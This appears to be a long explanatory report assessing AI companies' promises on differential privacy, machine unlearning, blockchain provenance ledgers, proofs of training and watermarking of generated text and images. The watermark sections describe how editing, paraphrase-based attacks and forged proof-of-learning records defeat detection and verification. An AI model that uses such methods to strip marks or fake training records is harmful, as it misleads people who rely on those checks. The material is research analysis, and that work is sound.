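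The new system also needs less noise, because it can schedule when to use each phone's data. In a live trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with a third of the old privacy budget left typing speed and corrections about the same. Daly and colleagues measure the budget as ρ, on a scale called zCDP, and a standard formula converts it:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the budget falls from about ε = 8.3 to 4.7. That is a real improvement, though still a permissive guarantee.

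This checking means that raw typing data now leave the phone, though only in encrypted form. People who liked federated learning because their words stayed on their own device may see that as a step backwards. The protected processors also have known security weaknesses, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge. The largest model Google has trained on the system has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

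### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove data from a model after training, for example when someone asks a company to delete their records. The only sure method is to retrain the model without them. That is easy for a credit scorecard, but for a large language model it means repeating a very expensive training run each time. Developers have therefore looked for shortcuts, such as further training that makes the model stop producing the unwanted text.

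A model that no longer produces a fact may still contain it, much as "debiased" word embeddings passed a test for bias while most of the bias remained. Du, Wang and Ren concluded in a 2024 paper, which Ramesh and colleagues cite, that unlearning text gives "a false sense of unlearning". To check a deletion properly, a tester would have to show that the model behaves like one that never saw the data, but normally no such model exists for comparison. Methods for checking are still developing, and Google Research announced a new framework for auditing unlearning in June 2026.

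Differential privacy comes close to solving this problem in advance, because it guarantees that the model would have been much the same without any one record. But a company could not honestly tell customers that their data had no effect on the model.

### How far the privacy promise could go

On the strong reading, a company would promise that nobody's data affect the model at all. No model that learns from the data can keep this promise. If changing one record never changes the probabilities of the possible results, then changing every record, one after another, doesn't either. The model would be the same whatever data the company used, so it could not have learned anything from them. None of the four companies promised this in 2018.

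In its weaker sense, a promise to protect personal data means a stated limit on how much any one record or person can affect the model. Such limits work under test conditions, including for a language model with a billion parameters, but they greatly reduce the model's quality. They also work in a product used by millions of people, but only for small keyboard models. Google went beyond encouraging private designs and built and shipped some, but it has not said that its leading models use them.

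Outsiders can verify the differential privacy guarantee in one case, the new Gboard system, provided its protected processors are secure. In other cases, they cannot determine ε, the limit on privacy loss, by examining the finished model, because ε depends on how the model was trained. Anyone can download VaultGemma and test it for memorised text, but finding none would not confirm that its ε is 2. NIST called differential privacy "a relatively mature technology" in March 2025, but said that a lack of standards can make it hard to use effectively. A company can truthfully advertise differential privacy at ε = 0.1 or at ε = 10, so customers need to know the value of ε and what the guarantee protects.

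## Tracing data and decisions with ledgers

A regulator who suspects that a lender's model is unfair will want to know which data the lender used, who checked it, and whether anyone has changed the records since. Deutsche Telekom promised "fully documented" systems in 2018, but ordinary documents are easy to change after something has gone wrong. Several technology companies proposed solving this with ledgers, usually blockchains, which several parties share.

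### What the companies offered

Microsoft released a preview of Azure Blockchain Data Manager in November 2019. In CoinDesk's *Microsoft Is Using Blockchain to Help Firms Trust AI*, Marc Mercuri, a manager in the company's cloud business, said a blockchain could make an AI system's algorithms trustworthy, along with all their input and output data. Microsoft's formal announcement, *Accelerating blockchain adoption in the enterprise* (2019), describes the product much more modestly, as a way to copy data from a blockchain into ordinary databases, and does not mention AI.

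IBM researchers Sarpatwar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Enabling Trusted Artificial Intelligence via Blockchain* that one organisation often collects the data, another trains the model and a third uses it. The user therefore needs the model's provenance, its documented origin and history, which they propose keeping on a blockchain. IBM's website also carries *How to build trust in AI with blockchain technology*, an article in which Kilroy, the head of a partner company, offers customers a "trail of truth" for their data.

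FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, applied in September 2018 to patent a ledger that tracks a model's requirements, data, variables and code. It received the patent, *Blockchain for data and model governance*, in February 2023. In FICO's *How to Use Blockchain to Build Responsible AI*, the inventor adds that the ledger records which scientists built each part, who tested it and which manager approved it.

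### How a ledger detects changes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in one loan record gives a completely different hash. For a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

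A ledger links its entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ joins the two end to end. If someone alters entry 3 in a ledger of 100 entries, h₃ changes and so do the 97 hashes after it. An auditor who wrote down the original h₁₀₀ can recalculate the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches.

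This works only if the auditor wrote down h₁₀₀. Someone who controls the only copy of the ledger can alter entry 3, recalculate every later hash in a fraction of a second, and present a new chain that looks consistent. At least one outsider must therefore hold a recent hash. A blockchain solves this problem by giving each participant a copy of the ledger and a procedure for agreeing on the next entry.

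The ledger usually stores a hash of the dataset rather than the dataset itself, which saves space and keeps the loan records private. The company can hash the records in pairs, then hash those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This lets it prove later that a particular loan was in the dataset without revealing the others. For a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

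### A perfect record of wrong data

Suppose a lender prepares a file of 100,000 past loans to train a credit model. An export error marks 4,000 of them as defaults, although the customers repaid them late but in full. A data engineer hashes the file, a colleague signs off on it, and the ledger stores the hash, both names and the date. A year later, an auditor hashes the file again and gets the same result, but the model still overestimates the risk of lending to people who pay late.

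The ledger helps once someone has found the mistake. The corrected file has a new hash, so the lender can look up which models its staff recorded as using the old version. But the ledger could not have revealed the mistake, because a hash function works the same way whether the labels are right or wrong.

Records about datasets are often wrong from the start. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023) audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and their error rates were above 50%. A ledger filled in from these sites would have permanently recorded the errors. The auditors corrected the records by tracing datasets back to their sources.

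A ledger can also be incomplete. Provenrail is a small vendor of hash-chained logs for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). On its page *Verifiable agent observability*, the company writes that "Completeness is never claimed", because an agent that bypasses Provenrail's software leaves no entry. A lender could likewise record one dataset and omit another.

The lender could even train the model on a different file. The ledger would hold hashes of the dataset and the finished model, but these don't show that the model was trained on that dataset.

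### What became of the products

Microsoft retired Azure Blockchain Service, which included Data Manager, on 10 September 2021, less than two years after Mercuri's interview. Microsoft's *Action Required* (2021) cites changes in the industry and "lowered interest in our existing offering", and directs customers to a similar service from its partner ConsenSys. According to ESJ (2021), the Microsoft service seems never to have left preview. The closure suggests that few customers had a problem they would pay Microsoft to solve with a blockchain. It is poor evidence against the technique itself, since hash chains work as designed.

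IBM tried again in January 2024, when it announced that it would develop a product with Casper Labs, a blockchain company, to track training data across organisations (IBM, 2024). The product would provide audit reports and a way of "rolling back" a system to an earlier version if its outputs turned out to be biased. Casper Labs expected a trial version within three months and later a listing in IBM's online marketplace. Its chief executive told Bousquette of the Wall Street Journal (*AI Has a Trust Problem. Can Blockchain Help?*) that the tool would reach the market in the third quarter of the year as part of IBM's AI governance platform.

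In October, Casper Labs, now called Prove AI, announced that it would build the product exclusively on Hedera, a different network, and did not mention the integration with IBM (Prove AI, 2024). Hedera supported the move with a grant and marketing, according to the Casper Association's *Update on Prove AI AG, formerly known as Casper Labs*.

Prove AI has since dropped the ledger from its description of itself. It now sells software for monitoring groups of AI agents, and the summary of its products and articles does not mention blockchains. A company white paper describes a design based on OpenTelemetry and Prometheus, two standard open-source monitoring tools. Prove AI still promises to trace how an AI system reached an outcome, but it evidently found it could sell this without a blockchain.

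FICO's ledger has been in use the longest. Scott Zoldi, the company's chief analytics officer and the principal inventor on the ledger's patent, said in Blockworks' *FICO’s Blockchain Usage — Now Patented — Boosted Firm’s Accountability* that trials began in 2018 and regular use in 2019. His group now uses the ledger in all its AI development projects. In Global Finance's *Managing Internal AI Innovators*, Zoldi described a team of about 300 data scientists in which one scientist builds a model, another checks the work and a third approves it. The ledger records each step, including mistakes and corrections.

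Zoldi reports fewer customer complaints, better models and fewer weekend emergencies, but he gives no figures and is describing his own invention. It is also unclear how far the ledger has spread beyond FICO. In 2023 FICO said it was making the technology broadly available to clients, but Bousquette reported in January 2024 that the company was still using it only internally and planned to release it to customers later that year. FICO was still promoting the ledger in 2025, after winning another award for it.

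### Would an ordinary log have been enough?

FICO's history suggests that most of the benefit came from its working procedures rather than the blockchain. In 2010, Zoldi introduced a tracking document for every model, covering its design, data, staff and success criteria, and writes that the blockchain replicates this approach. Before the blockchain, the team enforced its standard in meetings. The new tool improves on this by blocking a model's release until the team has recorded every test and approval, but ordinary workflow software can do the same with a database.

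The blockchain also prevents FICO's staff from altering the record undetected, but a signed log does too. One organisation keeps a hash chain, signs the latest hash with a private key, and sends it to an outside auditor every day. Nobody can then change last year's entries undetected without the auditor's help.

Such logs are common and can work without a blockchain. Git, the version-control program that most software developers use, identifies each version of a project by a hash that also covers the version before it. Web browsers rely on Certificate Transparency, a set of public append-only logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A single organisation runs each log, and outsiders monitor it for inconsistencies.

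Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told CoinDesk in 2019 that companies could track shipments for an AI model without a blockchain, but argued that a blockchain gives all of them a "shared, single version of truth". A shared version is useful if several organisations must write to one record and none trusts another to run it, as might happen with the data collectors, trainers and users in IBM's proposal. But those organisations could instead hire a neutral operator and each keep the signed hashes. Litan's argument is weak within a single company. Scott duFour, the chief information officer of a payments company, told Bousquette that using blockchain for AI governance was "a little like a hammer looking for a nail".

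The rollback that Casper Labs advertised requires a stored copy of the earlier model, not a blockchain. A ledger of hashes can confirm that the copy is the right one, but it cannot restore a missing copy.

### Proving which data produced a model

A more useful invention would connect the recorded dataset to the finished model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers save the model's parameters at regular checkpoints during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, starts from the saved parameters Wₜ, repeats the next k steps of training, and checks that

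‖W′ₜ₊ₖ − Wₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ

where W′ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's result and Wₜ₊ₖ is the developer's. The allowance δ is necessary because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so two honest runs rarely match exactly. If the record has 1,000 intervals of equal length and the verifier repeats 10 of them, the check takes 1% of the original computation.

Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much work as training the model honestly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues soon disproved this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022). They started from a finished model, invented a series of checkpoints leading up to it, and designed artificial data that appeared to connect them. The forgery passed the check and took less computation than real training.

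Some of the method's inventors then helped to attack it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues showed, for example, that a verifier who repeats only the intervals with the largest changes can miss a forgery hidden in the others. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theoretical understanding of how neural networks learn.

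Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) had more success in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A genuine checkpoint should predict the latest batch of training data unusually well, because a model briefly memorizes the examples it has just seen. Checks based on this effect, combined with a commitment in advance to the random choices made in training, caught all the attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning. These results are experimental, so a more sophisticated forgery might still pass. The verifier also needs access to checkpoints and training data, which companies guard as trade secrets.

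A zero-knowledge proof avoids that disclosure by proving mathematically that someone performed a calculation correctly on particular inputs, without revealing them. A bank could publish a hash-like commitment to its credit model, then prove to each applicant that this model produced their score. That would close one gap in today's explanations, which applicants cannot check against the bank's real model.

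The difficulty is that proofs require a lot of computation. For language models, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) presented *zkLLM*, a system that proves one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Without a proof, a modern chip can do the same run in about a second. A chatbot that proved every answer would therefore be extremely slow, but a bank that had to prove a few disputed decisions a week could tolerate the delay.

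Proofs of training are much further from practical use. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called Kaizen on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Checking the finished proof took only 130 milliseconds, however long the training had been.

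Google's VaultGemma has a hundred times as many parameters as that classifier and was trained on far larger batches. Even a hundredfold speed-up over the 2024 system would do little more than offset the extra parameters. Specially protected processors, like those Google uses for its keyboard models, are a faster alternative. They can attest to which program they ran, but outsiders have to trust the hardware.

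A valid proof of training would still not detect the lender's 4,000 wrong labels, because it would prove only that the lender had correctly trained the model on the data containing them.

### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Some customers hoped for more than a list of datasets. Icertis, a contract-software company, tried Microsoft's Data Manager with a model that predicts the risk in a contract. Its co-founder Monish Darda told CoinDesk that he could look up ten data points from two years earlier "that influenced my calculation of risk". A ledger can show that the ten contracts were on the list of training data, but this does not establish whether they influenced a particular score.

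Influence functions address that question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to estimate how the model's error on one case would change if a training example counted slightly more. For a training example z and a new case z′, the estimate is

influence(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example, and ∇L is the gradient of that error with respect to the parameters. The matrix H (unrelated to the hash function above) describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. A negative result means that giving z more weight would reduce the error on z′.

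H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 10 million parameters, it has 100 trillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did for language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In larger models, the most influential passages often shared the output's theme rather than its wording. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the prompt and answer.

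These estimates are hard to interpret. The natural test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions often match the results of this test poorly for neural networks, because they estimate something slightly different, the effect of small changes near the trained model. Darda's ten contracts might therefore get high scores even if a model trained without them would rate the contract the same way.

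The Allen Institute for AI released a simpler tool, OLMoTrace, in 2025. It finds long passages in a language model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the tool searches trillions of tokens in seconds. A user can check whether the model copied a sentence, or read the training document that contains an odd claim.

As Liu and colleagues warn, a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The same phrase could have come from many other pages, and a model can express an idea from a document without repeating its words. The tool also requires access to the training data. The Allen Institute publishes the data for its OLMo models, so anyone can use OLMoTrace on them. When a company keeps its data secret, only the company could run a similar search.

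### Logs under the EU AI Act

European law requires much less than the blockchain companies offered. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it operates. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the logs must also include, among other things, the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

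Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require a blockchain, a hash chain or any other protection against later edits to logs. A company could satisfy its wording with an ordinary log that an administrator can change, although other parts of the Act require high-risk systems to be secure. Article 12 also does not require a record of which training data influenced a decision.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for someone contesting a decision, since the Austrian phone customer's case lasted more than five years.

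### What ledgers could and could not deliver

A blockchain cannot make an AI system's data and algorithms trustworthy, contrary to Mercuri's claim. A hash depends only on a file's contents, so it cannot show whether those contents were true when someone recorded them. Zoldi acknowledged to Bousquette that a blockchain won't prevent bias or explain a model's answer, but said it can provide better records for people investigating either.

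At its weakest, a promise to trace data and decisions with ledgers means that a company keeps a record in which others can detect later changes. Engineers could do this long before 2018, and ordinary products such as Git do it. Proving that a recorded dataset produced a particular model works only under test conditions, with strong guarantees for small models and weaker ones for larger ones.

Outsiders can check a ledger if they hold an earlier hash and can see the files that the hashes refer to. An applicant who is denied a loan because of a FICO model normally has neither the hash nor access to the files. FICO writes that an external party could use its ledger to audit how it built a model, but the applicant still depends on FICO to give that auditor access.

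## Watermarking generated text

A watermark stays with generated text when someone copies it, because the signal is in the choice of words. A label attached to a file is lost when someone pastes the text into a new document. A ledger can show that a file has not changed since someone recorded it, but editing one comma gives the text a new hash, so a bank cannot use the ledger to tell whether a chatbot wrote the business plan in a loan application.

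Many existing detectors look for habits of style instead. They need no help from the company that made the model, but they get worse as AI writing becomes more like human writing. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, cite a limit that earlier researchers had proved:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The number d measures how much the two kinds of text differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If d is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its style detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. A watermark deliberately raises d in a way that only someone with the right key can measure.

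### The green-list method

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simple way to watermark generated text. Before the model writes each token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The same previous token always gives the same two lists, so a detector can rebuild them without running the model.

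The software then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red one by e^δ. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green. With δ = 2, the chance of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. But suppose "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack", and it is red while every alternative is green. "Obama" still has a 93% chance, so the watermark rarely forces a strange word into the text. For the same reason, it leaves little trace in predictable passages.

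To test a text of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones, G. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, a writer who knows nothing about the lists will use about γT green tokens. The test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation expected by chance. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, unmarked text averages about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 128 green tokens therefore has a z of 28/7.1, or about 4. An unmarked text has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of scoring above 4.

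Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested watermarking on about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens, generated by a small language model. The watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens (the tokens the watermark favours), and the test detected 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed were highly predictable, including some that the model had memorised from human writing.

The calculated false-positive rate is somewhat too low. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes that problem, but *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that the z-test produces more false positives in practice than the formula predicts.

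### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, which lowers text quality slightly but measurably. Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text to avoid that loss by changing only how the software picks a word from those probabilities. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice as a knockout tournament.

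The software hashes the last four tokens with a secret key and uses the result to assign each token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for every round of the tournament. The pattern looks random to anyone without the key. For a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. It pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher number in each pair advances, with ties broken by chance. The four winners are compared in new pairs using their second-round numbers, and the remaining two meet in the third round. The winner becomes the next token.

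A detector with the key recalculates the numbers for every token in a text and takes their average. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, while marked text scores higher because words with a 1 tend to win. Delbianco and colleagues give the expected average for the first round as

1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the chance that two draws from the model give the same word. With two equally likely words, C is 0.5 and the expected average is 0.625. With one word at 99% and another at 1%, it is only 0.505. A detector that used just the first round would need about 256 tokens of the first kind to reach a z of 4, but about 163,000 of the second.

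SynthID-Text generally uses 30 rounds, which gives more evidence per token. But each round leaves less choice among possible next words, and extra rounds don't help when only one word will do. This happens often in program code, where brackets have to close and variables have to keep their names. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer words, which leaves less room for a watermark.

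With two candidates in each match, every word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible patterns of 0s and 1s. Google calls this setting non-distortionary and tested it on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, about half of them watermarked. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within the range expected by chance. The setting still makes several answers to the same prompt more alike. Matches with more than two candidates give a stronger signal but reduce quality.

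### How well detection works

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, using 500 prompts for ordinary prose and 364 programming problems. For each prompt, they generated one answer with the watermark, one without it from the same random seed, and another without it from a new seed, to measure how much the model's output varies without the watermark. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts.

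| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC for prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Programs that passed their tests, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that passed their tests, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The watermark changed prose quality no more than a new random seed did. An AI judge that compared marked and unmarked answers preferred each almost equally often. On code, the watermark lowered Llama's correctness by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on Gemma's.

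Detecting the watermark in code was close to guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark because the model had so little choice in what to write. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. The watermark often cannot be found in code, which is a larger problem than reduced code quality, the main concern of users who objected to watermarks in code.

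Detection rates for prose could be higher with other models, detectors or watermarks. The models tested were small, and the researchers used a plain average rather than the trained detector that Google also provides. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, caught about 80% of 200-token passages at the same false-positive target. Fan (2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article for China Science Daily, that the rate was about 95% for psychology texts at 400 tokens.

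*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French developer Mistral in December, reported better results. Mistral's method caught 91–95% of 256-token responses at a false-positive target of 0.1%, ahead of SynthID-Text and textGrain. Mistral and OpenAI each tested their own method on texts they chose, so an outside comparison could change the ranking. Still, the results make it likely that the 39% was due more to a particular setup than to a limit of the technique.

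Editing weakens all these marks. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Part of the reason is that a token's score can depend on its neighbours. In a system like SynthID-Text, which uses the previous four tokens, a token keeps its signal only if the editor leaves all five alone. If an editor replaces a share s of the tokens at random, the remaining signal is

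(1 − s)⁵

or 59% after a 10% edit and 24% after a 25% edit. Delbianco and colleagues show that the length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of that figure. The detector would therefore need about three times as much text after the lighter edit and about eighteen times as much after the heavier one.

### What a flag proves

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but the meaning of a flag also depends on how many texts carry the mark in the first place. Suppose someone runs 10,000 texts of 200 tokens through a detector that catches 39% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

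| Share of texts with the mark | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 390 | 90 | 81% |
| 1% | 39 | 99 | 28% |

In the second row, most of the people the detector flags are flagged wrongly. Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than catching more marked texts. If a detector caught 91% of marked texts with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as Mistral reports, about 90% of its flags would be correct even if only 1% of texts carried the mark.

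A missing flag is also weak evidence. In the first row, an unflagged text still has a 6.4% chance of carrying the mark, down from 10% before the test. The text could also come from another company's model, whose mark this detector cannot read.

Even a correct flag does not show that AI wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A light proofread may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. An applicant who wrote a business plan in Spanish and had Claude translate it would therefore submit a marked document even though the ideas were their own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for press officers who use Claude to tidy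 or translate their own press releases.

### The impossibility theorem

Enough editing will defeat any watermark, since a person can rewrite every sentence. The harder question is whether a watermark can be designed so that removing it also spoils the text. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls such a watermark "strong" and proves that none can exist under two assumptions about the attacker.

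An attacker with limited computing power can, with high probability, turn a watermarked text into an unmarked one of at least equal quality if two assumptions hold. First, the attacker can judge whether one response to a prompt is as good as another. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a feasible number of these changes can lead from any good response to almost any other. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the watermarking method.

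The proof relies on the need to avoid false positives. A detector that rarely flags unmarked writing can flag only a small share of the good responses to a prompt. Someone who can freely change one good response into another will therefore probably end up with one that lacks the mark. The new text need not keep the original meaning. A student, for example, needs only another essay that would earn the same grade.

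Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, dispute how well the theorem's assumptions describe real attackers. They found that texts remained traceable to their starting points after hundreds of changes, so the attacks did not move freely among good responses. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with people. Attacks built on the theorem removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% once human reviewers excluded damaged texts.

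These experiments give reason to doubt that the theorem predicts what happens in practice, but they don't refute its proof, and they used models that are now old. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since a better model is also a better judge of quality. The theorem also matters less when an equally good model without a watermark is available, because people can use that one instead. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on open-weight models is difficult, because people run them on their own machines.

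Zhang and colleagues still see uses for a weak watermark, which survives copying and some specified edits. It can make cheating less convenient and help developers keep AI text out of their training data.

### From a withheld tool to default marking

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. In a statement quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, the company described its method as highly accurate but "trivial to circumvention by bad actors". It also worried that the mark could stigmatise non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing aid. Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI was also concerned that even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong flags at the company's scale.

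The objections to how people might use a detector were reasonable, but they did not make the watermark infeasible. Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024, published the method and released code for it.

Anthropic followed in August 2026, when the EU AI Act began to require machine-readable marking. It adopted a version of SynthID-Text and applied it worldwide, saying it had no lasting way to limit the mark by region. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. Nemecek and colleagues observed that critics called the watermark both easy to remove and impossible to escape, which contradict each other.

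At first, Anthropic watermarked only new models. By December 2026, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including many released before August. The watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

OpenAI reversed its position on October 5, 2026. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the company would mark output generated in the EU. Rijo wrote that marking would begin there within weeks in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, while businesses using OpenAI's API could choose whether to turn it on. OpenAI's opinion of the technique had changed less since 2024 than the law had. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

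### What outsiders still cannot check

Anthropic has assured users that its watermark adds no hidden characters, does not affect quality in practice, survives light editing and carries no information about who used Claude. The first claim is the easiest to confirm because anyone can inspect the text for hidden characters, and Nemecek and colleagues report that it is true.

To test the claim about quality, researchers would need pairs of answers from the same Claude model with the watermark on and off. Users cannot turn it off, and Anthropic has not released such pairs, although producing them would take little more than changing a setting. The results on Gemma and Llama make the claim plausible, but Anthropic has not disclosed which version of the method it uses or how strong the watermark is. It says it does not apply the watermark where an exact output is required, as in much code, but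 has not said how much text this leaves unmarked.

The assurance about identity is the hardest to test. The published SynthID-Text method embeds no information about users, but a company could give each customer a different key and later identify the source of a text by checking which key matches. Outsiders couldn't detect this from the output, so only an audit of the company's key management could settle the matter. Nobody has shown that Anthropic does this, but Anthropic can't prove to the public that it doesn't.

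When Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September, Anthropic had promised a detector but not yet opened one. Regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other organisations can now apply to use it in a private preview, which makes it easier for outsiders to test edited text. An approved researcher could measure how well the mark survives editing and how often the detector flags human writing. Anthropic's support page gives no error rates, so the public cannot yet judge how far to trust a flag. Fan reports that OpenAI also limits its detector to approved researchers and institutions.

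Companies keep watermark detectors closed partly by choice. Nemecek and colleagues point to experimental watermarks that only the company can produce but anyone can check with a public key. One reason for caution is that a public detector with a 1% false-positive rate would regularly lead teachers and employers to make false accusations.

### Grading the watermark promise

On the strong reading, a company promises that a detector can recognise everything its models write, whatever people do to the text afterwards. This is impossible as stated, because the answer to "2 + 2 =" cannot carry a watermark and a complete rewrite removes one. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, if their assumptions about the attacker hold, an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the text.

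The weak reading of the promise is that a company will mark its models' longer prose so that a detector can usually recognise unedited passages at a stated false-positive rate. Detection works under test conditions, though much better at 400 tokens than at 200 and hardly at all for code. Gemini's text has carried a watermark since 2024 with no measurable loss in user ratings, so marking also works in deployed products. The detectors' reliability on text from everyday use is less certain, because the published detection rates come from controlled tests.

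Outsiders can only partly check watermarks. Approved organisations can look for Anthropic's and OpenAI's watermarks, but they depend on each company for access and cannot inspect its keys. A person accused because a detector flagged a text generally cannot run the detector themselves.

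## Marking images, audio and video so that others can check

A picture has far more room for a hidden signal than a short passage of text, and its file can carry signed information about its origin. In their voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, AI companies promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and visual content and to provide tools for checking whether a piece came from their own systems.

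Marking images, audio and video helps only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives editing and sharing, a platform or detector reads it, and a person sees the label and understands it. Universal marking would need all of these steps to work for every generator and every platform.

### Hiding a signal in pixels or sound

A digital image stores the brightness of each pixel as a number, usually from 0 to 255. A simple watermark changes these numbers by too little for anyone to see. The software uses a secret key to produce a pattern w, which assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel, and adds a faint copy of the pattern to the image x:

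yᵢ = xᵢ + αwᵢ

Here α is the strength of the mark, for example one level of brightness. A detector with the key subtracts the image's average brightness m, multiplies each pixel by its value in the pattern, and takes the average over all n pixels:

s = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − m)wᵢ

The value of s is close to zero in an unmarked image, because the pattern is unrelated to the picture, and close to α in a marked one. It varies by chance by about σ/√n, where σ is the typical variation in brightness. For a million pixels with σ = 50, that is 0.05, so a mark of strength 1 is 20 standard deviations above zero. If someone crops the image to 100 by 100 pixels, the same mark is only two standard deviations above zero, which is weak evidence. The detector also has to find which part of the pattern the remaining pixels came from.

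JPEG compression can damage this simple mark because it saves space by discarding fine detail. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes a sturdier method, which changes the wave patterns that compression software uses to describe an image but requires more computation. Diffusion models gradually refine random noise into an image, so a company can also mark the image by planting a pattern in the starting noise. The detector then estimates that noise from the finished image and looks for the pattern.

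An audio watermark is a pattern, too quiet to hear, added to the sound wave. A longer clip gives the detector more signal to average, and OpenAI recommends clips of 10 to 60 seconds. A video watermark can use the frames, the soundtrack or both.

### How Content Credentials work

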